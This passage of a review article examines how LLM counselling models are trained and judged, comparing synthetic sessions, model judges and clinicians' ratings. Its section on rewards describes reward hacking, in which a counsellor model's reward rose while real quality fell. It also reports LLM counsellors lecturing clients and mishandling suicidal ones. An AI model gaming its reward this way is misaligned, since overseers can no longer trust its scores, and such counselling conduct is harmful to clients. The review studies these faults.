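Fine-tuning accounts for nearly all the improvement in the ratio. Choosing a strategy before replying can't explain the improvement by itself, because prompting for that barely raised the ratio. GRPO added little, but its reward didn't count reflections or questions. It scored the model's thoughts on format, reasonableness and agreement with the invented thoughts.

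The trained versions also asked a smaller share of open questions, which is worse by the usual standards of motivational interviewing but closer to what the human counsellors did. They seem to have picked up the habits of their training sessions, including some that a prompt writer might not want. A group that wants two reflections per question probably can't get that ratio by training a model on sessions that average 1.28. The program that labelled the replies was only a little over 70% accurate in tests, so small differences in the table mean little.

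Training can also change how often a model uses reflections, even when that isn't the goal. When Chen and colleagues used DPO to reduce pushy replies, the share of replies containing a reflection rose from 54% to 66% in Llama 3.1 8B, rose by less than two percentage points in Qwen3-8B and fell slightly in Qwen2.5-7B. In Qwen3-8B, the main change was a drop in directive phrases such as "you should", from 31% of replies to 22%, while average reply length stayed at about 50 tokens.

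### Do models inherit habits from synthetic sessions?

A model trained on sessions in which the counsellor repeatedly sympathises and then asks a question should learn to do the same. Fine-tuning works this way, but researchers have only inferred the effect for this pattern. Qi (2026) writes in *When Less Is More* that models "may" inherit such patterns, and Qi and Inaba are similarly cautious.

The closest measurement is of very short replies, such as "mm" or "that sounds hard", which let a client keep talking. Qi found almost none in four synthetic datasets. CACTUS, for example, has three in 491,304 counsellor turns. Such replies make up 4% to 21% of turns in three human-based datasets. Qi then tested models at points where a human counsellor had given one of these replies.

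| Model | Training or instruction | Short replies (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese** | | | |
| SoulChat2.0 | Synthetic sessions | 0.0 | 52 |
| MindChat | Synthetic sessions | 0.4 | 58 |
| PsyDial-Pi4 | Human-based sessions | 12.7 | 47 |
| Qwen3-8B | General prompt | 0.0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.4 | General prompt | 0.0 | 132 |
| GPT-5.4 | Told to prefer short replies | 97.2 | 9 |
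| **Japanese** | | | |
| KokoroChat-Full | Human sessions | 82.7 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | General prompt | 0.0 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 | Told to prefer short replies | 82.0 | 10 |

The models trained on human-based sessions gave more short replies than those trained on synthetic sessions, as expected if models inherit habits from their training data. But Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.4, which had no special counselling training, also gave no short replies with a general prompt. The synthetic sessions may therefore have failed to teach short replies, rather than made the models wordier. The two models trained on synthetic sessions wrote less than Qwen3-8B did.

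The share of short replies in the training data doesn't explain the results very well either. Short replies make up 4.1% of counsellor turns in PsyDial and 4.8% in KokoroChat, yet the models trained on these datasets, which also differ in language and other ways, score 70 percentage points apart. Every test moment called for a short reply, so a model that answered "mm" to everything would have scored 100%. GPT-5.4's 97% shows that it can follow the instruction, but the test doesn't measure whether it gives longer replies when they are needed.

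Weaker evidence suggests that training may also affect how a model asks questions. SoulChat2.0 comes from the same research as PsyDTCorpus, which has many closing questions. It beat CounselTrajLM on all three questioning skills in Qi and Inaba's test of single replies, but those scores measure the quality of the questions, not how often the model asked them.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could copy a set of sessions, remove the closing question from half the counsellor turns in the copy, and fine-tune the same base model on each version. Counting the closing questions that both models and the untuned base model produce would show how much of the habit came from the data. The same count would be useful for the Llama 3 8B model that Mandal and colleagues fine-tuned on their 760 sessions. That model improved on several benchmark measures, but the printed excerpts from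 the sessions contain many closing questions.

### Rewards that miss the point

A reward for "reflect before asking" that gives one point to any turn that reflects something before its first question can also reward poor replies. Suppose the sleepless client says, "I keep waiting for it to happen again." One reply is "Every meeting feels like a test. What would failing it mean?" Another is "You keep waiting for it to happen again. How many hours did you sleep?" Both earn the point, although the second only repeats her words and then changes the subject.

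Training could even favour echoes over real reflections. Suppose the model writes five of each, and the classifier that assigns the reward gives one point to every echo but misses one of the real reflections. The average reward is 0.9. Echoes score 0.1 above it and real reflections average 0.1 below it, so GRPO pushes the model towards echoing, which raises the measured compliance rate but makes the counselling worse.

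In one counselling study, quality fell while the reward rose. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write counselling replies. The reward was a second model's prediction of which replies clinical psychologists would prefer, rather than a simple count. It kept rising throughout training, but the score on MindEval, a separate test of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37.

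During training, the counsellor model picked up habits that the reward model scored too highly. By the end of training, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay", up from almost none. Other habits included asking several questions at once and restating the client's words for three or more sentences before asking a question. The restating resembles the echo in the example above, although nobody intended to reward it.

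Baldo and colleagues reduced the problem by having another model read samples of the replies during training and write penalties for habits that the reward seemed to encourage. With these penalties, the final MindEval score was 3.80. Retraining the reward model on about 15,000 extra pairs that targeted the known habits did not prevent the decline. The counsellor model developed mostly new habits, including farewells as short as "Night."

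Penalties can also discourage good technique. One penalty in the retrained run applies to replies that restate what the client said before asking the next question, which could deter simple reflections as well as padding. In the main run, one printed reply from the penalised model is shorter and more natural than the unpenalised version, but it opens with "Got it" and asks two questions, breaking the norm of reflecting what the client said before asking.

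Another problem with a fixed reward is that no single norm suits every turn. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to write new scoring criteria for each turn, which improved results on three benchmarks. For the sleepless client, such criteria could reward "mm" while she describes a meeting and a question once she stops. A general quality score would probably discourage the "mm". In Qi's Chinese test, model judges gave the human counsellors' short replies an average score of 0.46 out of 2.25, and GPT-5.4's long replies 2.23.

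## What clinicians and model judges report

Clinicians notice faults that a count would miss, but in published evaluations researchers rarely ask them to check a session against its prompt. Researchers instead ask which session is better or how skilful the counsellor seems. Using model judges to answer the same questions costs less. Several groups have compared model judges' scores with human scores and found reasonable agreement on simple labels, such as open questions, but much less on how well a whole session follows a style of counselling.

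### How four psychologists ranked four datasets

Mandal and colleagues took 100 of their sessions and matched each with one session about a similar problem from each of CACTUS, *MAGneT* and the set that Vu and colleagues generated with Gemma. Four clinical psychologists ranked the sessions, with two working independently on each group of four. The table gives average ranks, where 1 is best, and the share of sessions the psychologists marked as unsafe because the counsellor was harmful, dismissive or judgmental.

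| Dataset | Specificity | Competence | Authenticity | Flow | Unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | 1.79 | 1.67 | 1.43 | 1.48 | 0.5 |
| Vu and colleagues (Gemma) | 1.84 | 1.97 | 2.37 | 2.53 | 1.0 |
| CACTUS | 2.41 | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.00 | 3.0 |
| *MAGneT* | 3.97 | 3.98 | 3.99 | 3.99 | 1.0 |

Mandal's sessions came first on all five criteria, by a clear margin for authenticity and flow but a tiny one for specificity. The safety figures come from 200 judgements, two for each of 100 sessions, so 0.5% is presumably one judgement and 1.0% is two.

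The two psychologists' agreement on the four ranked criteria was between 0.65 and 0.74 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They probably agreed mostly that *MAGneT* was the worst dataset, and much less on how to rank the other three. If both always ranked *MAGneT* last and ordered the other three at random, the squared difference between their ranks would average 4/3 for each of those three and 0 for *MAGneT*, or 1 overall. Ranks drawn at random from 1 to 4 would give an average of 2.5, so alpha would be 1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6. By the same reasoning, an overall alpha of 0.70 corresponds to only about 0.25 among the other three datasets.

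All four psychologists also co-authored the paper. Clinicians' comments on the pilot sessions had already shaped the prompt, so the sessions were partly written to suit clinicians.

### How an obedient session becomes predictable

In a survey after the ranking, the psychologists praised the winning sessions for exploring one or two techniques in depth and for varying how the counsellor validated the client. But they said turn lengths were too consistent, with no clients who rambled or counsellors who explained too much. They also found the order of the sessions predictable, with a check-in about how the client was doing followed by the problem, an intervention and homework. They said counsellors kept using the same few techniques, such as restructuring thoughts, even when these weren't the best fit.

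A session can follow every rule in its prompt and still have these faults, because most of the rules set limits and few require variety. Mandal's prompt asks for three to five sentences whenever either speaker explains an experience or an idea. A session follows this rule if every explanation is four sentences long, but breaks it if a client rambles for nine.

Word limits have the same problem. Suppose two counsellors each average 15 words a turn over 20 turns. One always writes between 13 and 17 words. The other usually writes very little but once uses 120 words to explain why lying awake in bed can make sleeplessness worse. Only the second breaks the 64-word limit that Vu's group set, yet it probably sounds more human. Comparing the spread of turn lengths with that in human sessions would flag the first instead.

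The predictable order is harder to catch because it is mainly a problem across the whole collection. Opening with a check-in and ending with homework is a reasonable way to run a session of cognitive behavioural therapy, and it becomes tiresome only after many sessions, so a rule applied to one session at a time can't prevent it. Gong and colleagues found a similar sameness in the client's emotional course, which varied less between conversations in all eight synthetic sets they tested than in ESConv. They conclude that generated dialogues often have the intended properties, such as a positive ending, without showing recovery unfold as it does in conversations between people.

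Rodriguez-Juan, Arnaout and colleagues (2026), in *ODRA*, describe a conflict between the strict structure of cognitive behavioural therapy and the unpredictable resistance of real patients. Their method has the model reason from therapy guidelines while the client's resistance changes during the session. Licensed psychologists preferred its sessions to those from existing methods on 12 of 13 clinical measures. But this comparison with other synthetic sessions doesn't show that the order within a session has become less predictable.

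### One expert and four model judges

Vu's group had one expert score 35 sessions, five from each of seven models, on nine counsellor skills worth up to two points each. The skills include paraphrasing, validating emotions, closing the session properly and avoiding repeated phrases. Four model judges scored the same sessions on the same criteria.

| Model that wrote the sessions | Expert's average (of 18) | Model judges' average (of 18) |
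|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 15.9 | 16.6 |
| Mistral Large | 14.2 | 16.8 |
| Command A | 14.1 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 13.5 | 16.1 |
| Nemotron | 13.3 | 16.8 |
| QwQ | 13.3 | 15.8 |

The expert's average scores span 3.1 points, while the judges' span only 1.0. They also rank the models differently. The expert puts Nemotron in a tie for last place, but the judges put it second, and they rank the expert's favourite, Qwen2.5, fifth. The correlation between the two rankings is about 0.16, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. However, five sessions per model is a small sample, and QwQ's scores varied so much that even its gap from Qwen2.5 could be due to chance.

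Across individual sessions, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o were the judges whose scores correlated most strongly with the expert's, at 0.41 and 0.40. A correlation of 0.4 means that a judge's scores account for about 16% of the variation in the expert's. With only 35 sessions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.65. The judges' scores correlated somewhat more strongly with each other, at 0.40 to 0.57. Averaging several judges' scores reduces their individual errors but not the errors they share.

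Which generator scores highest can also depend on the judge. On a larger set of sessions, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave its highest scores to Gemma's counsellor, DeepSeek-V3 to Nemotron's and GPT-4o to Command A's.

Given these results, a high score from a model judge is weak evidence that a counsellor follows good practice. The judges gave four of the seven models average scores between 16.6 and 16.8, while the expert's averages for the same four ranged from 13.3 to 15.9. A high score is even weaker evidence that the counsellor followed the prompt, because turn length isn't one of the nine skills scored.

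The expert's comments are more useful than the totals for improving a prompt. In one session, the expert praised the counsellor for recognising the client's belief that she was a burden, but wanted a more direct question at a point where the counsellor kept searching for underlying beliefs. The expert also wanted simpler language than "Let's gently challenge this dichotomy".

### Which behaviours a model can recognise

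Model judges do better when they label one behaviour in one turn. In *Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention*, Cardozo, Brown and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with two trained coders on 72 counsellor messages from two Spanish practice sessions in which a chatbot played an adolescent. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compares the behaviour of an agent that prompts people to reflect with the agent's own system prompt. Models labelled all 17,930 turns, and two people coded a sample to test the models.

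Chen and colleagues compared their model judge's ratings of two harder qualities, keeping to the goal of change and respecting the client, with the consensus of three human coders. The table gives agreement as kappa.

| Study | Behaviour | Between people | Model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* | Open question | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Cardozo and colleagues | Giving information | 0.91 | 0.91 |
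| Cardozo and colleagues | Open question | 0.70 | 0.66–0.69 |
| Cardozo and colleagues | Closed question | 0.66 | 0.47–0.53 |
| Cardozo and colleagues | Simple reflection | 0.25 | 0.31–0.79 |
| Cardozo and colleagues | Complex reflection | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Chen and colleagues | Respecting the client | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Chen and colleagues | Keeping to the goal | 0.13 | 0.38 |

Models find open questions almost as reliably as people do because these questions have a recognisable form. Identifying complex reflections requires judging what the counsellor added to the client's words. GPT-4.1 found none, while one person found four and the other found three. With so few examples, the figures for reflections are very imprecise.

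Errors like this can badly distort a reflection-to-question ratio. One of Cardozo's two coders counted eight reflections and 33 questions, and the other counted six and 35, for ratios of about 0.24 and 0.17. GPT-4.1 labelled two reflections and 36 questions, a ratio of 0.06. A group relying on this judge would conclude that the counsellors reflected far less than the trained coders found.

If a group knows a model judge's error rates, it can correct the judge's totals. Suppose a judge detects 60% of the turns that contain a reflection and wrongly flags 5% of the turns that don't. If the judge reports reflections in 20% of turns, the true share is (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05), or about 27%. The error rates have to come from human labels on similar dialogues, since a judge may make different mistakes on longer turns or in another language.

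Results for whole sessions are mixed. In *TherapyGym*, the judge's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with those of two licensed practitioners. The practitioners agreed fairly well with each other on pacing (0.72) and on whether the counsellor sought feedback (0.66), but poorly on guided discovery (0.23), which means helping clients reach insights through questions. *TherapyGym* therefore left guided discovery out of its training reward. Seeking feedback is the skill closest to check-ins. For this skill, the correlation between the practitioners' scores and those of o3-mini, one candidate judge, fell from 0.47 to 0.19 when the prompt included examples, so a judge needs to be compared with people again after its prompt changes.

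Meng and colleagues' result is more worrying for claims about adherence. Two experts scored 120 synthetic sessions and agreed well on how closely the counsellor followed motivational interviewing (kappa 0.79), but the model judge's scores for the same quality had almost no correlation with theirs. This may be partly because the judge gave nearly every session a high score, which left little variation to compare. Its scores correlated better with the experts' on whether the conversation had depth (0.33) and made progress (0.36).

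Meng's experts also gave their highest empathy scores, 4.97 and 4.95 out of 5, to counsellors written by Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. These two had the lowest ratios of reflections to questions, well below the threshold for fair practice. The study covered only six models, and the ratios may be wrong because the models coded their own turns. Still, clinicians can evidently find a counsellor empathetic even when it appears to break the reflection rule.

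The best result for model judges comes from *Mind Companion* (2026), which describes a therapy agent with an animated body. Its judge's scores were too high but correlated with experts' scores at 0.72 to 0.86. The test used only ten pairs of replies, one from the agent and one from a human therapist in each pair. The experts rated the agent's replies much higher (5.30 to 3.52 on average). If the correlations were calculated across both kinds of reply, a judge that rated the agent's replies higher would correlate well with the experts even if it couldn't distinguish the agent's better replies from its worse ones.

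### Faults that survived 18 months of prompting

*How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examines the faults that remained after repeated attempts to improve a prompt. Over 18 months, seven trained peer counsellors wrote prompts based on cognitive behavioural therapy and tried them in 110 sessions, with themselves as the clients. They met weekly to discuss the faults and revise the prompts.

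Three licensed psychologists then reviewed 27 simulated sessions. The researchers made these from public transcripts of real text sessions by having a model write a new counsellor reply after each client message. The researchers identified 15 risks from both sets of evidence, all of which persisted across models and prompting strategies. Several, such as poor handling of suicidal clients, are more serious than breaking a style rule.

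Many of the others concern ordinary conduct. The model wrote long replies that left the client little room to respond, and one psychologist called the result "more like a lecture than a therapy session". It offered solutions before asking for context, overused phrases such as "I hear you", and agreed with harmful beliefs instead of helping the client examine them. In several sessions, it labelled completely different thoughts as black-and-white thinking. This last fault resembles the narrow set of techniques that Mandal's psychologists noticed, although here the clients' words came from real people.

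The study is qualitative, so it can't show how often each fault occurred or which prompt reduced it most. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3, and newer ones may follow a length rule better. The simulated sessions used fixed client messages, so a client couldn't object to a lecture or correct a misunderstanding, but the length of the replies and the early advice still came from the model.

### Longer sessions and shorter turns

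Clinicians who reviewed Mandal's early sessions preferred longer sessions that unfolded gradually. Other groups' prompts limit each counsellor turn to a sentence or two, or to fewer than 64 words. The two are compatible in principle, since a long session can consist of short turns.

Long sessions and short turns conflict when the counsellor has something to explain. The sessions that the psychologists in Mandal's study liked best introduced a technique, worked through examples and planned homework around it. A two-sentence limit forces the counsellor to spread this over several turns. Long sessions give the client time to open up and the counsellor time to explore a technique properly, while short turns protect the client's share of the conversation. But the psychologists didn't favour sessions for length alone, and *MAGneT* came last even though its sessions average 42 turns, the most of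 the four datasets.

Real counsellors can be much briefer than any of these limits require. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote new counsellor replies for 34 real sessions with people who used alcohol or other drugs. Human coders found a reflection-to-question ratio above 2.8 for the models, compared with 1.2 for the psychiatrist who had conducted the sessions. The psychiatrist's median turn was 7 words long, while the models' medians were between 27 and 46. A 40-word reply nearly always has room for a reflection, so a model can score well on the ratio while talking far more than a human counsellor would.

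Clinicians also disagree about pace. Vu's group had clinicians compare two replies to a parent whose adult daughter had asked for space. One reply explored what being "too involved" meant to the parent. The other said the daughter had the right to make her own choices and suggested finding a balance. One clinician chose the exploratory reply, reasoning that a therapist should find out why the client has come before offering an answer. Another chose the direct reply, reasoning that a parent who struggles with other people's boundaries may need to hear that message clearly.

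A more flexible rule might keep most counsellor turns under 20 words but allow two longer ones per session. The counsellor could then say "Mm" while the sleepless client describes the meeting, and later use 100 words to explain how to keep a sleep diary.
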